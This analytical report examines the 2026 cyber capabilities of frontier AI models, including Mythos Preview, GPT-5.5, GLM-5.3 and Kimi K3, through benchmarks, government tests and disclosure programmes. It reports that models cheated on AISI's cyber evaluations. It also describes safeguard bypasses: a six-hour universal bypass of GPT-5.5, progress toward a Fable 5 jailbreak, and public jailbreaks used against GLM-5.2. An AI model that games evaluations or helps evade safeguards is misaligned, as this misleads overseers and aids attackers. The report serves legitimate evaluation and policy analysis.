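| 12 June | 15 | Nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
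| 1 July | 18 | Anyone, as Fable 5 again |
| 6 October | 32 | Security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access |

Claude Fable 5 was the first model of this strength that Anthropic sold to the public. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests with the classifiers on, but nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. If the safeguards held, the 9 June release did not give the public access to the model's hacking skill. Mythos 5 is the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

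Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both new models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government acted because Amazon researchers had reported getting Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The interruption may have done defenders little harm, since Anthropic's other models stayed available, but it showed that they can suddenly lose access to a closed model.

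On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private group on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day it was announced. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed where the model was hosted from Anthropic's past practices, which an earlier leak from the AI training company Mercor had revealed. The Next Web adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

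The demonstration makes the central claim credible. The group reportedly carried out no attacks, and it used a hosted model without copying the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But Bloomberg reported that the group still had access after two weeks. Anthropic's classifiers monitored Mythos Preview for misuse but blocked nothing, because blocking would have hindered the partners' work. They would not have blocked an intruder using a partner's access either.

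David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. That is a guess, but planners can't rule out that an attacker had the model during the restricted period.

### Evidence that the skill was new

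To attack a program through an unknown flaw, an attacker must find the flaw and then build an exploit for it. Anthropic's clearest evidence is about building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control another 29 times. The system card lists 250 trials for this benchmark, which implies that 72% produced working exploits.

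Both models started from the same flaws, so the test measured their ability to build exploits separately from their ability to find flaws. It was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic had left out the sandbox that normally confines malicious code. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across the tests, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably.

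Another internal benchmark covers about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model gets one run per entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

To look for unknown flaws in a project, Carlini and colleagues had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then each took one file, read the code, ran the program to test for suspected flaws, and reported any they found with a demonstration. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. People gave the model almost no guidance beyond a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability.

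The best-known result is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When another computer acknowledged receiving data, OpenBSD checked the end of the acknowledged range but not the start. An attacker could choose a starting number so far away that the subtraction used to compare positions overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the same number as both below one limit and above another, followed a null pointer, and crashed. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

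Some of the showcased flaws were less dangerous than their age suggests. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. Their stronger examples included an attack that gave a stranger full control of a FreeBSD file server. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

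Outsiders could check little of this in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was keeping those secret. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that will let others confirm later that Anthropic already had the details. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

AISI had access to the model and reported its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders,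 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI called the model a major advance in exploit development but found no clear evidence of a similar jump in vulnerability discovery.

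### Whether small open models could already do it

The main challenge to Anthropic's account concerns the discovery of flaws. In April the security start-up AISLE gave small open-weight models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased, and reported that some of the models recognised several of the flaws. If models that anyone can download already had the skill, it had arrived before Anthropic announced it, and restricting Mythos Preview could not have delayed it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejecting as "just not true" the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

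Recognising a flaw in selected code is much easier than finding it in a whole project. The OpenBSD costs give a rough idea of the difference. A small model shown the relevant code has a task closer to the $50 run than to the $20,000 search, because somebody has already located that code.

A test on selected code can also miss false alarms. Suppose a project has 2,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a serious flaw. A small model spots the flaw 80% of the time when shown that function, but also raises an alarm on 5% of the sound ones. A test using only the flawed function gives the model a score of 80%. On the whole project, the model flags about 100 functions, and someone has to check them all to find at most one real flaw.

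AISLE's side has a good answer to part of this, because small models are cheap enough to run on every function and software can do some of the checking. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool available to anyone, to separate real crashes from imagined ones. But the model must first write an input that triggers the crash, which is a step towards an exploit. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it can build exploits to test its own findings.

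The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview examined the code. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it worked at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. The evidence against the sceptics includes Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

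Neither case is decisive. Earlier tools had left little to find in curl, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Epoch AI counted published high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations, and its counts were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

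Anthropic later used a version of the sceptics' argument in its own defence. It re-examined the flaws described in Amazon's report and found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and several weaker closed models could also identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had described the flaws as minor and previously known, so these results support AISLE's argument only for easy cases.

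Together, the tests support AISLE's claims about recognising flaws and Anthropic's claims about building exploits. They don't show how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws unaided. A fair comparison would give a small model and Mythos Preview the same unfamiliar projects and the same budget, then count confirmed flaws and false alarms.

Finding flaws and reliably building exploits therefore need different start dates. Anthropic acknowledges that public models could find many flaws before April 2026, so defenders could start looking without an invitation to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a model that could reliably build exploits soon after 24 February, and the public learned of it on 7 April.

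### GPT-5.5, sixteen days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. By 30 April AISI had judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, and Willison pointed out that, unlike Mythos, it was generally available. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores on expert-level challenges of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so its two scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to finish "The Last Ones".

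However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 managed three. The newer version also finished AISI's other range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The Decoder had reported that GPT-5.5 could not solve it. Ten attempts are too few to establish a difference as small as six against three, but the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also suggest that Mythos Preview is stronger.

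On that index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, and the version of Mythos Preview that the partners had was about seven months ahead. The trend would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July 2026 and Mythos Preview's in early November, a difference of about four months of normal progress, though the two estimates have overlapping intervals. The difference did not show on many of the older benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum. On AISI's six longest tasks, for instance, Mythos Preview succeeded every time and GPT-5.5 failed only on one, which it solved once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

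The partners had exclusive use of a model comparable to the early Mythos Preview for 16 days after the announcement, and some had already had access for several weeks before it. Their lead in exploit building lasted longer. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but AISI had needed only six hours to find a universal bypass for the version it tested. A skilled attacker could therefore have had much of the capability by late April, six weeks before Anthropic was ready to sell a model of this class to the public.

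This also weakens the forecast in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. One rival had already come close, and the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came close later that year.

### What defenders found and what they fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

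Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures for these show where the work slowed down:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview put in these categories | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among the checked ones | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
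| Flaws reported to maintainers, including some without a prior check | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

People had checked only 28% of the flaws the model flagged, and it was right about most of those. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. For each flaw, Anthropic or a security firm had to reproduce the problem, look for an existing fix, and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then had to design a repair. This took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

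Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust figures without details. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: its usual 90-day period before publishing a flaw had not ended, it had probably missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. The first two reasons suggest that maintainers would eventually fix well over 14% of the flaws.

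However, the overload was likely to get worse, because Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity to report, more than it had reported so far, and planned to keep scanning. By late May, the head start had led to far more discoveries than repairs in open-source software.

Companies that repair their own code did much better. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws by 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic also launched a security product based on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, and customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks. With enough staff, companies repaired more using the weaker model than overworked volunteers did using the best one. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

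### Access for some defenders and time for all

Project Glasswing gave a small group early access, but most organisations that depend on software are not in it. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme had about 200 members after its expansion, which is at most about one in a thousand of those who would need the tools by that estimate.

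The best argument for the programme is that the partners' work protects people outside their own organisations. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations in the June expansion, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. One repair by such a company can protect all of its users, even if none of them have access to the model. Giving scarce access to these companies is probably better than allocating it at random.

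But users are protected only after they install the fix. Suppose Anthropic reported a serious flaw on 7 April and the maintainer fixed it in the average two weeks. The fix would have come out on 21 April, two days before GPT-5.5. Anthropic, by the convention it follows, would have kept the details secret for about another 45 days, until early June, so that users could update. A hospital that tests every update for three months would still have been exposed in July.

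A published fix can increase the danger for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits, and GLM-5.3 later did the same with Firefox's fixes. When Glasswing partners publish more fixes, everyone else has more updates to install in less time. Fortune (2026) warned that AI was finding and exploiting flaws so quickly that defenders might be left exposed.

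Organisations outside the programme had no access to the model, but the public announcement meant they could start preparing on 7 April. That month, AISI advised installing security updates regularly, controlling who can log in, and keeping full records of activity. Anthropic similarly recommended faster updates and a second login step. None of these measures requires an advanced model. The time these organisations had to prepare depended mostly on how fast they could update.

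Defenders without an invitation got direct access in stages. Fable 5's classifiers blocked general users from searching for software flaws. Anthropic then relaxed this in Fable 5.1, which lets them look for flaws in source code but still blocks riskier work. The October programme opened stronger tools to security professionals who apply and qualify. This gave uninvited defenders their first regular way to get those tools, six months after the announcement.

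## UK and US government tests with system safeguards switched off

SaferAI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 failed partly because Claude kept refusing. Governments can avoid much of this problem because developers give them versions of models that the public can't use. Between May and July 2026, the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI published tests of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. For the July tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI ran the American closed models without classifiers or other system-level safeguards.

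### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each require a particular hacking skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, breaking weak encryption, or working out what a program does without its source code. To allow comparison with older models, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks, which it sorts by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
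|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI compared average success rates to find the earlier closed model with the most similar results. Since 43 of the 70 tasks are in the two easiest of the four difficulty levels, models with similar averages could still differ on the hardest tasks. AISI checked this for GLM-5.2, and it matched the same closed models at all four levels, although the expert level has only eight tasks.

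The second kind of test is a cyber range such as "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines in four sections and has to complete the steps in order. AISI gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averages the number of steps it completes. If a model gets stuck at step 11, the test doesn't measure whether it could have done the later steps. AISI also can't tell from the step count whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

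### CAISI's 400-point scale

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, the method from educational testing that Epoch AI also uses for its capability index. CAISI's version is simpler. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own slope, whereas CAISI assumes that a given difference in capability changes the odds of success by the same factor on every task. For a model with capability *C* and a task of difficulty *D*, both in points:

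chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *C*)/400))

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On any task, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the other model's odds of success, and a model 200 points ahead has about three times the odds.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published scores of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore 460 points:

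ratio of odds = 10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

This ratio has a different effect on tasks of different difficulty:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance on a task | Claude Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The difference would be small on easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 would succeed six times as often on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. CAISI gives each model's score a margin of error of 28 points. If those errors are independent, the odds ratio is between about 11 and 18.

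These scores give equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity. It measures lag on either scale by finding the earlier American model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The two institutes' results put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro between four and eight months behind:

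| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's overall scale | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 |
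| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 |

AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The results for GLM-5.2 support this, especially since CAISI independently found it comparable to the same closed model. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro support it less well. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for hacking even when it came out. This implies a lag of more than seven months, which AISI's summary figure leaves out.

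The five-month and eight-month estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro likely differ for two reasons. First, AISI's narrow tasks cover only hacking, which makes up one fifth of CAISI's overall measure. Second, CAISI included two benchmarks that developers could not easily prepare for. On one of these, PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, where DeepSeek scored 74% and Claude 79%.

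Outsiders can't inspect an unpublished test, so they have to trust CAISI's choice of tasks. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. The alternative is to rely on tests the developer selects. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. DeepSeek itself claimed a longer lag of about three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

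Both open-weight models did worse on AISI's range than on its narrow tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the companies that made the two open-weight models. His explanation is plausible, but AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so one difficult step could explain much of the longer lag.

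All the closed models in the table came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances as quickly. The four-month lag in June meant that the public could download models roughly as capable at hacking as February's closed models, but open-weight models may not match April's by August.

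### Kimi K3 and the difference between a crash and an exploit

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot released it on its own service on 16 July and before the company published the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so defenders had the results four days before the planned date. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, published the government's results for GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after that model's weights were published, so they gave defenders no advance warning.

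On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It also finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, making it the first open-weight model to do so in these tests. With only ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

The institutes' other test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to attack V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, collected 41 V8 flaws that Google had already fixed. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the code that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to discover anything. Lee and Brumley divided the work of building an exploit into 16 achievements:

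| Stage | Achievements | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Make V8 run the faulty code |
| Triggering | 3 | Make the vulnerable copy misbehave where the fixed one does not |
| Control inside the sandbox | 4 | Read and change memory within the area V8 confines code to |
| Control outside the sandbox | 5 | Locate, read and change memory elsewhere in the program |
| Takeover | 2 | Redirect the program, then run any code the attacker wants |

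A program checks each achievement automatically. To test whether a model can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the program puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. V8's normal defences stay on, which makes this test harder in one respect than Anthropic's Firefox test, which ran without the sandbox.

CAISI's score is the percentage of possible achievements a model earns, so a model can score well above zero without building a complete exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. If all 16 achievements were possible for every flaw, a model that triggered each flaw perfectly but went no further would score 31%. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading American models did on an average of 20 of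 the 41 flaws.

That is a large gap, but until recently most closed models fell short too, as Kimi K3 did. Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in the spring of 2026, and only GPT-5.5 built a complete exploit, for a single flaw, while Claude Mythos Preview built 18. So when the institutes tested Kimi K3, no model had been able to build complete exploits for more than a few months.

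The institutes did not give Kimi K3's lag in months or name the American models in the comparison. Those models averaged 76.2%, well above the 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5 in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which suggests that the institutes included newer models. The range results still allow a rough estimate of the lag. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, between the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and the 22 of the early Mythos Preview, announced in April. This puts it three and a half to six months behind at the end of July. For complete exploits, the results give only a minimum lag, because Kimi K3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level more than three and a half months after Anthropic announced that model.

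The Decoder suggests that the closed models' safeguards may have helped keep Kimi K3 behind. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned from those answers how to program but not how to build exploits. If this is right, classifiers lengthen the lag as well as stopping individual attackers. However, the results would look the same if Moonshot had given the model little training in hacking.

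### What the safeguards-off comparison measures

CAISI disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. It left the refusal training in every model, open or closed, and did not test any weights modified to remove refusals. It therefore compared closed models in a form that few outsiders can use with open-weight models that an attacker would probably modify first.

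Different comparisons are useful for dating different events:

| Closed model | Open-weight model | What the comparison dates |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off | As published | When the public can have roughly what the developer has |
| Classifiers on, no attempt to evade them | As published | When an ordinary user gets more help from the download than from the product |
| Classifiers on, with a skilled attacker trying to evade them | Refusals removed, with good tools added | When publication gives that attacker something new |

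The published lags are for the first row. They are a poor guide to what people could already do with the closed product, which may be more or less than the lags suggest. Claude Fable 5 was on general sale when Kimi K3's weights came out, but Anthropic had found that it made no progress on cyber tests with its classifiers on. For someone who didn't try to get around the classifiers, Kimi K3 was then the better hacking tool, even though the strongest American models were far more capable.

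By the time Kimi K3's weights were published, a skilled attacker who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in April could have been using a model better at building exploits than Kimi K3 for three months. The release gave such an attacker privacy and freedom from bans, but no greater ability to build exploits.

Refusals by the open-weight models hardly affected the hacking results. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

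CAISI tested the safeguards separately, on the public versions of Claude and GPT-5.5 with their classifiers on. It ran GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone who downloaded it would. In one test of 30 openly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

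In another test, CAISI gave the models ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a safeguard stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with hacking when a request isn't openly malicious. A test with only openly malicious requests would have made the model look much safer than it is.

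These tests still don't provide the third comparison in the table, because CAISI used only prompts and public jailbreaks. It describes its results as a lower limit on how easy a model is to misuse. To measure what publication adds for a skilled attacker, the institutes would have to let the same experts attack both models and record how much each achieved in a fixed time.

### Token limits and the price of a run

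Test scores depend on how much computing the model may use. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its narrow tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, four times the limit in the lag study. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

This doesn't necessarily make the measured lags too long. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that newer models generally reach higher scores with large token budgets than older ones do. They tested only closed models, but if weaker open-weight models also gain less from extra tokens, a higher token limit would widen the gap. AISI checked this for its narrow tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using all 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

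The limit on the range is harder to dismiss because it covers what a model reads as well as what it writes, and a model working through a long attack keeps rereading its earlier work. If it rereads 100,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps, it uses the full 100 million on reading alone. A model that takes many small steps can therefore run out of tokens when it could still make progress. CAISI reduces this problem on its hacking-competition benchmark by counting each token of repeated input as 2% of an output token.

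The limit probably doesn't explain Kimi K3's failure to build complete exploits. Lee and Brumley limit ExploitBench runs by the number of turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. CAISI used the same limit of 300 turns for GLM-5.2. If the joint test used this limit too, Kimi K3 could use as many tokens as it needed in each turn.

McFadyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should compare models over a wide range of matched budgets. Giving each model the same number of tokens is a fair way to compare the models themselves, but an attacker is more likely to be limited by money. AISI estimates that a full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Claude run would pay for about 71 DeepSeek runs.

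Repeated runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds. If Kimi K3's true chance of finishing the range is 10%, nine independent runs give it a 61% chance of finishing at least once, about the same as one run by a closed model that succeeds 60% of the time. On a company's real network, though, someone might notice the failed attempts.

### Weak elicitation and better tools

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, such as adjusting its instructions and tools. AISI thinks its limited elicitation made it underestimate the open-weight models only slightly. But even small changes in elicitation can matter. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai on mathematics benchmarks, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

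CAISI took precautions against this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the model was working properly. This rules out a faulty installation, but the model might still hack better with different tools.

Two tests by a security researcher suggest that the underestimate could be more than slight. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) used ten penetration tests based on flaws that his team had found in real systems, including one that allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so a developer could not have trained a model on them. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only about two months earlier. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, put GLM-5.1's stronger successor, GLM-5.2, four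 months behind. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM-5.1.

Days later, Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, reported that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, together matched Claude Opus 4.7 when the better of their two results was counted on each test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the tests differently, so it sometimes succeeded where GLM-5.1 failed. A full set of tests cost $3.57 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $129.24 with Claude.

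GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek together had twice as many tokens as Claude, and even a single model does better with two attempts than with one. Lebovic replies that cost is usually the real limit, which is reasonable given the difference in price. A fairer test of combining models would compare how much GLM-5.1 improves with a second attempt to how much it improved with DeepSeek's help. There were also only ten tests, and most involved websites and business software, where open-weight models may be closer to the frontier than they are at attacking browsers.

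The software around a model (its harness) can also change the result. In Lee and Brumley's study, GPT-5.5 built its one complete exploit only when using OpenAI's own programming tool. With the study's standard tools, it could redirect the program but not run code of its choice. Advice during the task helped some models and hurt others. Better tools can get a model past the last step, but they didn't give the other public models the skill they lacked, and they probably would not have brought Kimi K3 near 20 complete exploits.

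An attacker can choose the best combination of open-weight models and keep improving the tools, while the institutes tested each model alone with standard tools. The delay before the public had Claude Opus 4.6's level of skill at attacking websites and business software may have been closer to two months than four. The gap in building browser exploits is too large for the known weaknesses in the tests to explain.

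### Defences and cheating

AISI's ranges have no defenders, and the designers of "The Last Ones" deliberately left a route through the network. Both features matter more for judging the danger than for measuring the lag between closed and open-weight models. As long as they help both kinds of model equally, the lag stays about the same. The institutes concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run only that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access.

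A less obvious problem is cheating, where a model finds a shortcut to the answer and can get credit for a skill it doesn't have. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The measured lag is too long if closed models cheat more, and too short if open-weight models do. ExploitBench is better protected than most tests because its random checks require a working exploit, so Kimi K3's weak performance on it is one of the more reliable results.

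## GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: similar cyber capability in downloadable models

In July 2026, AISI warned that the lag it had measured between closed and open-weight models did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the hacking advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 seemed far behind that month because it could not build a complete exploit for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Two later Chinese models came much closer. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, downloadable from August, is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloadable from November, matches the newer Claude Mythos 5 at attacking some simulated networks. Because of the danger, Z.ai delayed publishing its weights and Moonshot tried to make its model worse at hacking.

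### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners could examine the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also sold access before releasing the weights, through a programming interface and subscriptions from $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 28 August.

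The model's hacking skill had partly surprised its developer. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it only through further training. Some of that training rewarded the model for finding security flaws in practice environments, so Z.ai expected it to get better at finding them. But its ability to exploit flaws grew much faster, as these results from Z.ai show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
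|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, on finding known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench, on building exploits for V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, successes within two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, successes within six hours | 39 | 130 |

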